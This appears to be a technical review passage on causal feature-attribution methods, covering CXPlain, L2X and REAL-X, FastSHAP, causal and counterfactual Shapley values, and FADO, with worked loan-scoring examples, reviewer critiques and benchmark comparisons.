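An example from Pearl, used in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022), helps explain the first assumption. The season influences both how long a farmer runs a sprinkler and how much rain falls. If the farmer's records leave out the season, sprinkler use this week may help predict rain next week. Sprinkler use would then count as a cause of rain, although turning on a sprinkler doesn't change the weather. Once the records include the season, sprinkler use no longer improves the prediction.

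Observational data can't usually confirm these assumptions, but Schwab and Karlen argue that both hold for a trained model. The model computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs come first. On deterministic hardware and software, nothing outside the inputs influences the output.

This is correct for the output, but CXPlain's scores concern the error, which also depends on the true label, and a model's inputs rarely include everything that influences the label. Schwab and Karlen's definition also doesn't match their formula. The definition concerns how well we can predict the model's output, whereas the formula measures how well that output predicts the label.

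### Attentive mixtures of experts

The formula comes from a network that Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, designed to produce predictions and importance scores together. Each feature, or group of features, has its own small network, called an expert, which receives no other input. Expert i produces a contribution cᵢ, a gating network gives it a weight aᵢ, and the output is the weighted sum:

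y = Σ aᵢcᵢ

The weights are positive, sum to 1 and serve as the importance scores.

Ordinary training does not require the weights to reflect importance. In one experiment, the network classified tumours into five types of cancer from the activity of 100 genes, and it put all its weight on a single gene for each type. Schwab and colleagues added a second training objective. For each expert, an auxiliary predictor learns to predict the label from the internal states of all the other experts, and one more predictor uses the internal states of every expert. The difference between this last predictor's error and the error of a predictor missing one expert measures how much that expert's feature helps. Training then adjusts the weights to match these differences, scaled to sum to 1, while also aiming for accurate predictions.

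With the second objective, published studies supported all ten of the genes that the network ranked highest, compared with two of ten without it. They supported eight of the top ten genes from SHAP and eight from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. In a test on demand for medical prescriptions in England, the network calculated importance scores in 2 seconds of processor time, while SHAP took more than eight days.

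The second objective reduced the network's accuracy on the prescription data. Even with this objective, the network misclassified 2.16% of tumours, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary network. The approach also works only for networks with this structure, so a bank couldn't use it to explain a model it already had.

Schwab and colleagues contrast their scores, which measure how much each feature reduces the error, with Shapley values, which measure how much each feature changes the output. Their scores take less computation because computing them involves removing one feature at a time instead of trying every combination. Schwab and colleagues attribute the reduced computation to measuring error rather than output, but an analyst could also remove one feature at a time when measuring changes in the output.

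### The algorithm

CXPlain keeps the idea of comparing errors but doesn't require a special network. It needs only the outputs of the model being explained, so the model can be of any type. Given N training examples with p features each, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on each example X and calculate the loss ε(X), which measures the distance between the output and the true label.
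2. Mask feature i, for instance with zero or its mean, run the model again and calculate the new loss ε(X without i). Repeat this for every feature.
3. Calculate the change in loss, Δεᵢ = ε(X without i) − ε(X).
4. Divide each change by the sum of the changes to get the feature's share, ωᵢ = Δεᵢ / Σⱼ Δεⱼ.
5. Train an explanation model, which receives only X, to output estimates âᵢ of these shares.

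Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and estimated shares:

KL = Σ ωᵢ log(ωᵢ / âᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. If the true shares are (0, 1) and the explanation model outputs (0.2, 0.8), the divergence is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

Calculating the shares takes N(p + 1) runs of the original model. For images, Schwab and Karlen reduce p by masking blocks of neighbouring pixels, since removing one pixel rarely changes the output much. They used 196 blocks per image in their experiments, so 10,000 training images would require 1.97 million runs. Once trained, the explanation model produces each explanation in one run. Schwab and Karlen also train several explanation models on resampled data to estimate how uncertain the shares are.

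CXPlain follows Granger's definition less closely than the earlier network did. The earlier network's auxiliary predictors are trained without the missing feature, whereas CXPlain replaces the feature's value in the input to an already trained model, and the resulting errors can differ greatly. In the bank's example, f = 10·X2, and having a job (X1) equals having paid the bills (X2) nine times in ten. Suppose the true label always equals 10·X2. For an applicant at (1, 1), masking X2 with its mean, 0.5, lowers the output from 10 to 5, which gives a squared error of 25. A predictor trained on X1 alone would output 9, which gives a squared error of 1.

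In Pearl's terms, CXPlain performs the intervention do(xᵢ = substitute) on the model's input and records how the loss changes. The calculation is therefore close to the interventions in the previous section, although it originates in Granger's work. It differs mainly in using the loss as the outcome and keeping the other inputs at their actual values.

### Why an explanation model is needed

The shares from step 4 are already an explanation. Schwab and Karlen acknowledge that the explanation model is unnecessary when true labels are available, as they often are while engineers develop a model. But when a bank scores a new applicant, it doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay, so it can't calculate the loss. The explanation model can still estimate the shares because it requires only the applicant's features.

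This also limits what the explanation model can learn. Two applicants with identical features may have different labels, and therefore different shares, but the explanation model has to give both the same estimate. The average KL divergence is lowest when that estimate is the mean of their shares. If half of such applicants have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.5, 0.5), the best estimate is (0.7, 0.3), which is wrong for all of them. A CXPlain explanation therefore estimates how much each feature typically matters to the error for inputs like the one it explains.

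### Features that make a prediction worse

Masking a feature can also reduce the loss, if the feature was misleading the model. The shares don't always reveal this. Consider again an applicant at (1, 1), with squared error as the loss and the mean, 0.5, as the substitute. The output is 10 with all features, 10 with X1 masked and 5 with X2 masked. The results depend on the true label:

| True label | Loss with all features | Loss with X1 masked | Loss with X2 masked | Changes in loss | Shares |
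|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | (0, 25) | (0, 1) |
| 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | (0, 0) | undefined |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 | (0, −75) | (0, 1) |

X2 makes the prediction exactly right when the label is 10 and much worse when the label is 0, but the shares are the same in both cases because dividing −75 by −75 removes the sign. When the label is 7.5, outputs of 5 and 10 are equally wrong, so the shares are 0/0 even though X2 doubles the output.

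When some features help a prediction and others harm it, the shares can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Schwab and Karlen describe. For example, if the changes in loss are 30 and −10, they sum to 20, and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The KL divergence would then require the logarithm of a negative number, and the explanation model couldn't output these shares because its final layer produces only positive shares that sum to 1.

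Any working program therefore has to alter such values before training. Users of Schwab and Karlen's public *CXPlain* software choose a loss function and a masking operation. Its instructions recommend masking with zero for tables and images, but include no rule for negative changes. Replacing negative changes with zero would turn (30, −10) into shares of (1, 0), so the second feature, which made the prediction worse, would look irrelevant. Using absolute values would give (0.75, 0.25), so it would look helpful.

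### Tests on digits and photographs

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten eights from threes with 99.85% accuracy, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in photographs with 96.73% accuracy. For 100 test images from each set, they used several methods to rank the pixels by importance. They then masked the top 10% of pixels in the digits and the top 30% in the photographs, and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell, using the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's output. A larger fall suggests that the method found pixels the classifier relied on.

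On the digits, CXPlain performed about as well as the best competitor, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The explanation model for this result was a U-net, a type of network designed to divide images into regions. CXPlain did significantly worse with a simpler network. On the photographs, CXPlain significantly outperformed its best competitor, LIME. Integrated Gradients did relatively poorly on both sets.

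Schwab and Karlen took the absolute values of all attributions to put the methods on the same scale, which probably helped CXPlain in the comparison. SHAP and LIME produce negative attributions for pixels that count against the predicted class, so a pixel with a strongly negative attribution could then rank among the most important. Masking such a pixel would tend to raise the classifier's confidence, which lowers the method's score. CXPlain's outputs are always positive, so the change didn't affect them.

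Schwab and Karlen also compared the explanations by eye. In a photograph of a gorilla, SHAP and LIME assigned substantial importance to the wall behind it, while CXPlain assigned almost all the importance to the animal. They regarded this as a strength. But a classifier can learn to recognise gorillas partly from their surroundings, and an accurate explanation would then include the wall. In a final experiment, they applied CXPlain to a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that classified short messages as positive or negative. CXPlain gave the highest scores to words with obvious emotional connotations, but the experiment included no numerical test.

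Training the U-net took 499 seconds for the digits and 372 seconds for the photographs, excluding the time needed to calculate the shares. Once trained, CXPlain explained images significantly faster than SHAP and LIME, and about as fast as gradient-based methods. Schwab and Karlen ran SHAP and LIME with 10,000 altered copies of each image. Calculating the shares directly for an image with a known label takes 197 runs, about a fiftieth as many. A good part of the gain in speed therefore comes from masking one block at a time, which doesn't require an explanation model.

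### The reviewers' objections

*CXPlain* was published in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the published reviews, two of the three anonymous reviewers objected to how the paper presented causality. One had expected Pearl's framework and was disappointed to learn, well into the paper, that it used Granger's. The other worried that most readers would think the paper was about interventions. According to this reviewer, Schwab and Karlen replied that they weren't trying to estimate what would happen if a feature's value changed. That reply is odd because their algorithm changes one feature's value at a time and records the result, although it tries only one substitute value. The published paper states more clearly that the scores are causal only in the sense that they measure how much a feature improved the model's predictions, and that they don't imply any causal relationship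 in the real world.

Two reviewers doubted that the explanation model was necessary. One initially thought CXPlain calculated a single set of shares for a whole dataset, and didn't see why anyone would do more than report it. After Schwab and Karlen explained that each input has its own shares, this reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 but still wanted a clearer account of its purpose. The other argued that people mostly need explanations when a model fails, and that nothing guarantees the explanation model will be accurate in those cases. The experiments provide little evidence on this point because, at the reported accuracies, the model would misclassify about three of 100 test photographs and probably none of 100 test digits.

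The same reviewer objected to tying importance to the true label. If a group of pixels changes a classifier's answer from one wrong class to another, the loss may stay the same, so the pixels get no importance even though someone debugging the classifier would want to know about them. The label of 7.5 in the table above has the same effect.

Using the model's own output in place of the label would solve several of these problems. In the bank's example, the changes in loss at (1, 1) would be (0, 25) whatever the applicant later did. No change could be negative, because the squared error with all features would be zero. This would also match Schwab and Karlen's stated definition, which concerns predicting the output. However, the scores would no longer measure whether a feature helps the model predict the label correctly. And since nobody would have to wait for the labels, speed would be the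 only remaining reason to train an explanation model.

A third reviewer criticised masking features one at a time, which amounts to assuming that their contributions add up. This does little harm when a decision requires two features together. The earlier classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, so masking either feature can overturn a correct approval, and both get credit. But when either of two features would be enough by itself, masking one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The reviewer accepted that masking features one at a time saves computation but called it an extreme approximation that the paper should acknowledge.

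This reviewer also questioned the use of a single substitute value. In the bank's example, masking X2 with zero turns "paid the bills" into "didn't pay the bills", and has no effect on an applicant who didn't pay them. The reviewer recommended two papers that average over a distribution of substitutes instead, and the published version of *CXPlain* cites both as possibly more principled alternatives.

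In the last major objection, the reviewer suspected that the tests' measure of success was closer to CXPlain's training objective than to those of its competitors. The arithmetic supports this. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the true class. The block whose masking raises this loss most is also the one whose masking most lowers p and the log odds of the true class. With the same substitute value, CXPlain's training targets therefore rank individual blocks exactly as the test would. The remaining difference is that the test masks many blocks at once. The results are good evidence that an explanation model can learn its targets and apply them to new images, but weaker evidence that those targets are better than other definitions of importance.

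According to NeurIPS's summary review of *CXPlain* (2019), the reviewers nevertheless found the authors' response compelling. The summary called the paper "a solid, well-supported addition" to research on explaining neural networks.

### Explainers that hide the answer in the explanation

Jianbo Chen and colleagues had already trained networks to produce explanations with L2X, a method introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018). L2X trains two networks together. For each input, a selector network chooses a fixed number of features, and the second network predicts the original model's output from those features alone. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the aim as choosing the features that carry the most information about the output. But according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the training objective measures this information only if the original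 model and the second network both output the true probabilities given the features they receive.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the second network can fail this condition badly. They set L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit's shape. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, which the second network had learned to decode.

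To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on randomly chosen sets of pixels, so it couldn't learn the code. Given the pixels L2X selected, this classifier identified only 11.4% of the digits, about as many as guessing would. The team also proved that the problem extends beyond this experiment. If the features fully determine the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every additional feature, then the best strategy for two networks trained together is to select at most one feature per input.

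These methods can also omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, doctors should look at images of the heart. If the result is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could use the blood test to choose the right images and then leave the test out of the explanation.

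Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, trains the second network on random sets of features, independently of the selector. On the digits, the separate classifier identified 86.7% of images from the pixels that REAL-X selected. Two radiologists ranked the explanations that four methods gave for 50 chest X-rays. The average rank, where 1 was the best, was 1.08 for REAL-X and 3.57 for L2X.

CXPlain avoids this kind of collusion because it computes its training targets from a fixed model before the explanation model exists. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise it for masking with default values, which produces off-distribution inputs on which the original model may behave unpredictably.

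### Learning Shapley values directly

CXPlain's general recipe is to calculate many explanations and then train a network to imitate them. This could work for other kinds of attribution, but calculating enough Shapley values for a training set would take far too long. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train an explanation model without calculating any Shapley values in advance. They draw a random set S of features and adjust the explanation model's outputs φᵢ to reduce

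[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where v is the value function, ∅ is the empty set and the sum runs over the features in S. They draw some sizes of set more often than others and require all the φᵢ together to sum to v(all features) − v(∅). With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs that minimise the average of this expression are exactly the Shapley values.

The earlier Shapley example shows why. In it, v was 0 for no features, 2 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and 10 for both. FastSHAP would minimise (2 − φ₁)² + (6 − φ₂)², subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 10. The individual values sum to only 8, and the total error is smallest when the missing 2 is split equally. This gives φ₁ = 3 and φ₂ = 7, the same values as before.

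FastSHAP avoids two objections to CXPlain because it removes features in combination and needs no true labels. But its default value function is the observational conditional expectation, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use. For the bank's applicant at (1, 1), the conditional values are 5 with no features, 9 with X1, and 10 with X2 or both. The resulting Shapley values are 2 for X1 and 3 for X2, whereas masking X1 in CXPlain never changes the loss. Users can choose a marginal value function instead, and FastSHAP remained accurate with one in a test on data from a bank's marketing campaign.

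Jethani and colleagues also tested CXPlain on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, two sets of photographs with ten classes each. CIFAR-10's images are very small. They removed increasing portions of each image in order of importance and recorded how often an evaluation network still agreed with the original model. The average agreement over all portions is the exclusion score, for which lower is better. They calculated an inclusion score in the same way, but showed the evaluation network only the most important portions, so higher is better. GradCAM, another method in the comparison, locates important regions from the gradients inside an image network.

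| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

CXPlain had the lowest inclusion score of eight methods on both datasets, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. It came fifth and third on exclusion. These results are much less favourable than those in the original paper, but the test gave FastSHAP an advantage similar to the one that the NeurIPS reviewer suspected CXPlain of having in that paper's tests. The evaluation network learned from randomly masked images to imitate the original model, and FastSHAP's value function came from a network trained in almost the same way.

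The two methods were equally fast once trained, taking about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 images. For 1,000 images from Imagenette, KernelSHAP, the standard sampling version of SHAP, took 18 hours and GradCAM took 18 seconds. Training CXPlain on Imagenette took 93 minutes. Including training, CXPlain takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 85 images, but less than GradCAM only after more than 350,000. An explanation model is therefore most useful to somebody who has many predictions to explain and can't use gradients, for instance because the original model isn't a neural network.

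More recent work has extended trained explainers to estimate effects in the world. The explainer in *FADO* (2026) learns from a large collection of synthetic datasets, then estimates the effects of intervening on each feature in a new data table.

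## Taking account of how features affect one another in the world

Marginal Shapley values and CXPlain's scores leave out the effects that features have on one another in the world. If having a job helps people pay their bills, and a bank scores applicants only on whether they pay their bills, these methods assign the job no importance. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that indirect causes like the job should be assigned some. A genetic marker, for instance, may affect a prediction strongly but only through other features, and people wouldn't normally leave it out when tracing an outcome to its causes.

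Their argument draws on norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's psychological account of how people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. What counts as normal depends on the context. Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature, and it is 13 °C on both an autumn day and a winter day, which is cool for the first and mild for the second. Marginal Shapley values compare both days with the same average temperature, so they explain both predictions the same way.

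### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but use a value function that describes interventions in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The features outside S take the values they would have after the intervention. The intervention changes those that S affects, and the rest keep their usual distribution.

For the bank's applicant at (1, 1), v is again 5 for no features and 10 for any set that contains X2 (paid bills), so only v({X1}), the value for having a job, depends on the method. The Shapley value of X1 is

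φ₁ = ½ [v({X1}) − 5] + ½ [10 − 10]

and X2 gets the rest of the 5 points by which the score exceeds the average. Conditional Shapley values are 2 and 3, as before, because v({X1}) is 9. Causal Shapley values are the same if jobs lead people to pay their bills, but if good health causes both, v({X1}) is 5 and the causal values are 0 and 5.

Another applicant, at (0, 1), has no job but has paid the bills. The marginal values are again 0 and 5. If jobs lead people to pay their bills, v({X1}) is now 1, and the causal values are −2 and 7. Paying the bills gets more credit here because it is unusual for somebody without a job, just as 13 °C is unusual in winter.

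Each causal Shapley value also splits into a direct and an indirect part. Setting feature i after the features in S changes the model's input and may also change the distribution of the features not yet set. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when xᵢ goes into the model and the remaining features keep their distribution under do(X_S = x_S). The indirect effect is the further change when their distribution shifts to the one under do(X_S = x_S, Xᵢ = xᵢ). Averaging each effect over all orders in which the features can be set gives the two parts.

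Suppose again that jobs lead people to pay their bills. If X1 comes first for the applicant at (1, 1), entering its value into the model doesn't change the score, so its direct effect is 0. But the probability of having paid the bills rises from 50% to 90%, which raises the expected score by 4. If X1 comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value of 2 is therefore entirely indirect, and X2's value of 3 is entirely direct.

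Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects, but they don't always equal the direct part of a causal value. The marginal value of X2 is 5, while the direct part of its causal value is 3. In the causal calculation, when X1 comes first, it raises the expected score to 9, so X2 adds only one point.

### Four causes of the same correlation

Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could produce the same data, using a linear model that ignores X1:

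- In a chain, X1 causes X2, as season affects temperature, which then affects bike rentals.
- In a fork, X2 causes X1. Season might determine both a hotel's occupancy and the temperature, for instance, with X1 as the temperature.
- A confounder is a hidden common cause of X1 and X2, such as a genetic predisposition to both obesity and sleep apnoea.
- In a cycle, X1 and X2 affect each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

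In the fork and under a hidden confounder, setting X1 doesn't change X2, so X1 gets no causal credit. In the cycle, Heskes and colleagues assume that after an intervention on X1, X2 settles into its conditional distribution given that value of X1, so the causal and conditional values are the same.

Christopher Frye and colleagues had proposed another way to use causal knowledge in 2019. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, and they use observational conditional expectations. In the chain, X1 must come first. It raises the expected score from 5 to 9 and X2 raises it from 9 to 10, so the asymmetric values are 4 and 1. Heskes and colleagues also combined the restricted orders with their own value function, which gives asymmetric causal values. The results for the applicant at (1, 1), with the value for X1 first, are:

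| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Fork | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Confounder | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Cycle | 0, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

Neither marginal nor conditional values change with the causal structure. Frye and colleagues' values give a job 2 points when a hidden confounder causes the correlation, although getting a job wouldn't raise anybody's score. Both kinds of causal value avoid this mistake, but they give different results for the chain. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between them depends on the context. They cite evidence that people mostly blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours 4 and 1. A theory that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios favours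 2 and 3.

Restricting the orders makes the values unstable, as Heskes and colleagues show with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the input is (0, 1). Knowing one input leaves the expected output at 1/2, so whichever feature comes second adds the other 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4. If an analyst then draws an arrow from X1 to X2 in the causal diagram for an effect of strength zero, X1 has to come first. The asymmetric values change to 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, even though the model and the data are the same. Causal values that use every order stay at 1/4 each.

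This is a serious weakness, because analysts often draw an arrow when they simply can't rule out an influence. The jump also leaves X1, the supposed root cause, with no credit, which is the opposite of what asymmetric values are meant to do.

### Working with a partial causal order

Exact causal Shapley values can require a complete causal model, which analysts rarely have. Heskes and colleagues require the analyst only to sort the features into groups, with causes before effects, and to state why the features within each group are correlated. If the reason is a hidden common cause, setting one feature leaves the others in its group unchanged. If the features affect one another, the others respond as they would if the value had been observed instead of set. Later groups respond to earlier ones in the same way. The analyst must also assume that no hidden factor links features in different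 groups.

Putting every feature into a single group gives marginal Shapley values if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional Shapley values if they affect one another. So both older definitions can describe effects in the world, but only under these extreme assumptions.

Heskes and colleagues applied the procedure to data on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a set of decision trees to predict daily rentals from the long-term trend, the season and four weather variables, and placed the features in that causal order. They then compared the model's predictions for two days in 2012 with similar temperatures: 6,117 rentals on 10 October, at 13 °C, and 6,241 on 3 December, at 13.27 °C. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and causal values attributed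 them to both season and temperature.

The causal values fit the way people might talk about the two days, but the example doesn't test whether the values are accurate or useful. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies. The implementation was also crude. It represented the season by the sine and cosine of the date and treated these as two features with a hidden common cause, so it could set one without changing the other and produce dates that don't exist. It also drew missing values from a normal distribution, which doesn't fit points on a circle.

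### do-Shapley values and what records can identify

In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, which divide an outcome Y among the features using the value function v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. Y can be an outcome in the world, such as whether an applicant repays a loan. Without experiments, an analyst can calculate these values only if the causal assumptions and the observational data together determine them.

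A variation on the bank's example shows how this can fail. Suppose having a job may help people pay their bills, good health may help them both get a job and pay their bills, and nobody has recorded applicants' health. To find v({X1}) at (1, 1), the analyst needs the average score if everybody had a job. Half of the applicants already have one, and 90% of that half have paid their bills, which contributes 4.5 to the average. The records don't show what the other half would do if they had jobs. They would contribute 0 if none of them paid and 5 if all of them did. So v({X1}) could be anywhere from 4.5 to 9.5, and the Shapley value of X1 anywhere from −0.25 to 2.25, however many records of this kind the analyst has.

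A paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, listed by the Munich research centre MCML, proves that it is enough to identify the effects of intervening on each feature alone, rather than on every set of features. With n features, the analyst therefore has n conditions to check instead of 2ⁿ.

The paper also gives an exact algorithm, which avoids repeating calculations for sets that have the same value. Once somebody sets X2, for example, X1 no longer matters to the bank's score, so {X1, X2} has the same value as {X2}. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of irreducible sets, those that can't be simplified in this way. With n features, this number ranges from n to 2ⁿ, depending on the causal diagram. In a chain of 20 features where only the last affects the outcome directly, a set's value depends only on the member furthest along the chain, so 20 calculations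 replace about a million. If there are too many irreducible sets to go through, an accompanying estimator can work with as many as the analyst can evaluate.

### The case for explaining the model alone

Janzing and colleagues hold that an explanation of a model should concern its inputs. By that standard, causal Shapley values are clearly flawed, because they can give X1 two points even though the formula 10·X2 doesn't contain X1. The values can also change when the model doesn't. For example, if a new benefit helped unemployed people pay their bills, having a job would get less credit, even though the bank was still using the same formula.

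*FADO* objects in a footnote that Janzing and colleagues' result holds only if no feature causes another. But Janzing and colleagues applied the result to the entries that a model receives, which don't affect one another. The objection would be fair if the variables stood for facts about applicants instead. Heskes and colleagues recognise this distinction but choose not to make it, because they want the explanation to include relationships in the world. The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on whether an explanation should include those relationships.

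Accounting for how features affect one another is difficult in practice because the causal diagram is usually unknown. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that repairing the mathematical problems of Shapley values brings a further complication, the need for causal reasoning. They also doubt that Shapley values suit what people want explanations for.

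One response is to learn the diagram from data. Data alone usually narrow it down only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of diagrams that imply the same statistical independences. For example, "jobs lead to paid bills" and "paid bills lead to jobs" belong to the same class, but one gives causal values of 2 and 3 and the other gives 0 and 5. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos et al., 2026) therefore estimates a list of possible explanations instead of a single answer, which shows the uncertainty about the diagram. In most of its tests, these explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal and conditional values were, even when the method had learned the wrong class.

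### Debugging, advice and fairness

Somebody debugging a model needs to know what the model itself responds to. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates this with two networks that recognise handwritten digits whose hue correlated with their identity. One network received the coloured images, while the other received greyscale versions and so couldn't use hue. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two networks. Values based on interventions were zero for hue in the greyscale network and positive in the other.

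Interventions in the world can also mislead an engineer. In another experiment, two classifiers judged whether a person in a photograph had an open mouth. Smiling often opens the mouth, so the researchers tried to stop one classifier from relying on smiles. They reweighted its training data to make smiles and open mouths independent. In a sample of 80 photographs, the sign of the causal Shapley value for smiling generally did not distinguish the two classifiers. A smile can still affect the reweighted classifier by opening the mouth, so smiling still gets credit. The direct part of the value would leave out this indirect effect, so it would be more useful for debugging.

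Applicants who want a better decision instead need what researchers call recourse. Suppose an applicant at (0, 0) wants to raise their score from 0 to 10 by the time they next apply. Finding work may still help, even though the marginal value of X1 is 0. Suppose X2 copies X1 unless some outside factor flips it. This applicant has neither a job nor paid bills, so no flip occurred. If the outside factor stays the same, finding work will lead them to pay their bills and raise their score to 10. If good health is instead the common cause of X1 and X2, and the applicant's health doesn't change, finding work will leave the score at 0.

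The causal Shapley value doesn't measure how much finding work would help this applicant either. In the chain it is −2 for X1, which correctly indicates that lacking a job lowers the score, but finding work would add 10 points. Shapley values divide up the difference between a score and the average, whereas the applicant needs to know the effect of a particular action from their present position. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues have therefore argued that recourse should recommend actions and use a causal model to predict their consequences, rather than just find the smallest change to the form that would reverse the decision.

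Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no method that gives a single attribution can always point people towards a change that would help them and also be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar attributions. Suppose a bank approves small loans of up to $10,000 and secured loans of at least $30,000, and applicants can change their request by at most $10,000. Someone who asks for $19,000 has to ask for less, and someone who asks for $21,000 has to ask for more. As the request rises from $19,000 to $21,000, the attribution must either jump from negative to positive, which is not robust, or pass through zero, which gives no advice to an applicant who needs it. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several attributions instead.

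In disputes about fairness, it often matters whether a feature affects a decision directly or through another feature. The moving company's hiring system ignores gender but rejects applicants with low lifting scores, so gender has no direct effect on its decisions but may have a large indirect effect through lifting ability. An auditor needs the direct effect to check whether the company uses gender, and the indirect effect as well to check whether the system disadvantages women. The auditor would still need other evidence to judge whether the job really requires heavy lifting.

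### Individual cases and an impossibility theorem

Causal Shapley values describe average effects, which can be wrong for an individual. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who catches flu despite having a flu shot. Giving everybody the shot would reduce the proportion of people who catch flu from 82% to 1%, so its causal value is −0.81. But the shot never causes flu in this example, so Alice would also have caught flu without it, and the shot made no difference to her.

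Lee and colleagues take this into account in their counterfactual Shapley values. They consider only outside factors compatible with everything observed about the case. For each set S of features, they compare the actual outcome with the outcome the same person would have had if the features in S had taken the values of a random member of the population. The Shapley formula then averages what each feature adds to this difference. For Alice, the value of the shot is 0.

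Counterfactual Shapley values belong to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, so computing them requires more than data. Lee and colleagues' Explanatory Impossibility Theorem applies when the features X and the outcome Y are binary and every combination of their values has a positive probability. It shows that the tightest bounds on any feature's counterfactual Shapley value, taken over all SCMs that produce the distribution of X and Y, are exactly as wide as they would be without the data.

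Two SCMs from the same report illustrate the problem. In both, X1 is a fair coin toss and Y equals X2. In the first, another toss determines whether X2 copies X1 or reverses it. In the second, X2 is the result of that other toss. Both SCMs produce the same records, and a randomised trial on X1 couldn't distinguish them either, because Y equals 1 half the time whatever X1 is. But changing X1 would always have changed Y in the first SCM and never in the second. If all three variables equal 1, the counterfactual Shapley value of X1 is therefore positive in the first SCM and zero in the second.

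The theorem doesn't directly cover a deterministic model's output, because each input has only one possible output and every other combination of input and output has zero probability. Knowing the model still doesn't solve the problem. In the coin example, the formula Y = X2 is known, but how X1 affects X2 is uncertain. If an analyst can supply a causal diagram as well as data, Lee and colleagues search for the lowest and highest values compatible with both.

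According to the bibliography of *FADO*, the 2026 report *Improving Causal Explanations*, by the same researchers, proves that no method, including SHAP and LIME, meets all their criteria for explanations without causal assumptions. This result is broader than the 2025 theorem, which concerns only counterfactual Shapley values.

### FADO: estimating effects on the real outcome

*FADO* needs no causal diagram and doesn't explain a model's output at all. For each feature in a table of data, it estimates how much an intervention would change a real outcome Y:

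τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y)

The features are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the outcome is 10·X2, as in the bank's formula. Then τ₁ is 8/5 = 1.6 if X1 causes X2, and 0 if the two have a common cause.

To train FADO, Seth Flaxman and colleagues generated SCMs at random from 11 families, which included linear and nonlinear equations and hidden confounders. They simulated a table of data from each SCM and calculated the true effects from its equations. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict these effects from the table alone. The main version handles tables with 3 to 15 features.

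When several SCMs fit a table equally well, the best prediction is the average of their effects, weighted by how common each SCM was in training. If the two explanations for jobs and paid bills were equally common, the best estimate of τ₁ would be 0.8, which is wrong under both. The training data therefore replace the causal assumptions an analyst would otherwise have to state, and are harder to inspect than a diagram.

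The researchers tested FADO on 500 new SCMs of each kind. They compared it with SHAP and with LiNGAM, which infers a causal diagram on the assumption that effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. The table gives each method's correlation with the true effects for SCMs with five features:

| Kind of SCM | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
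| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Small neural networks | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
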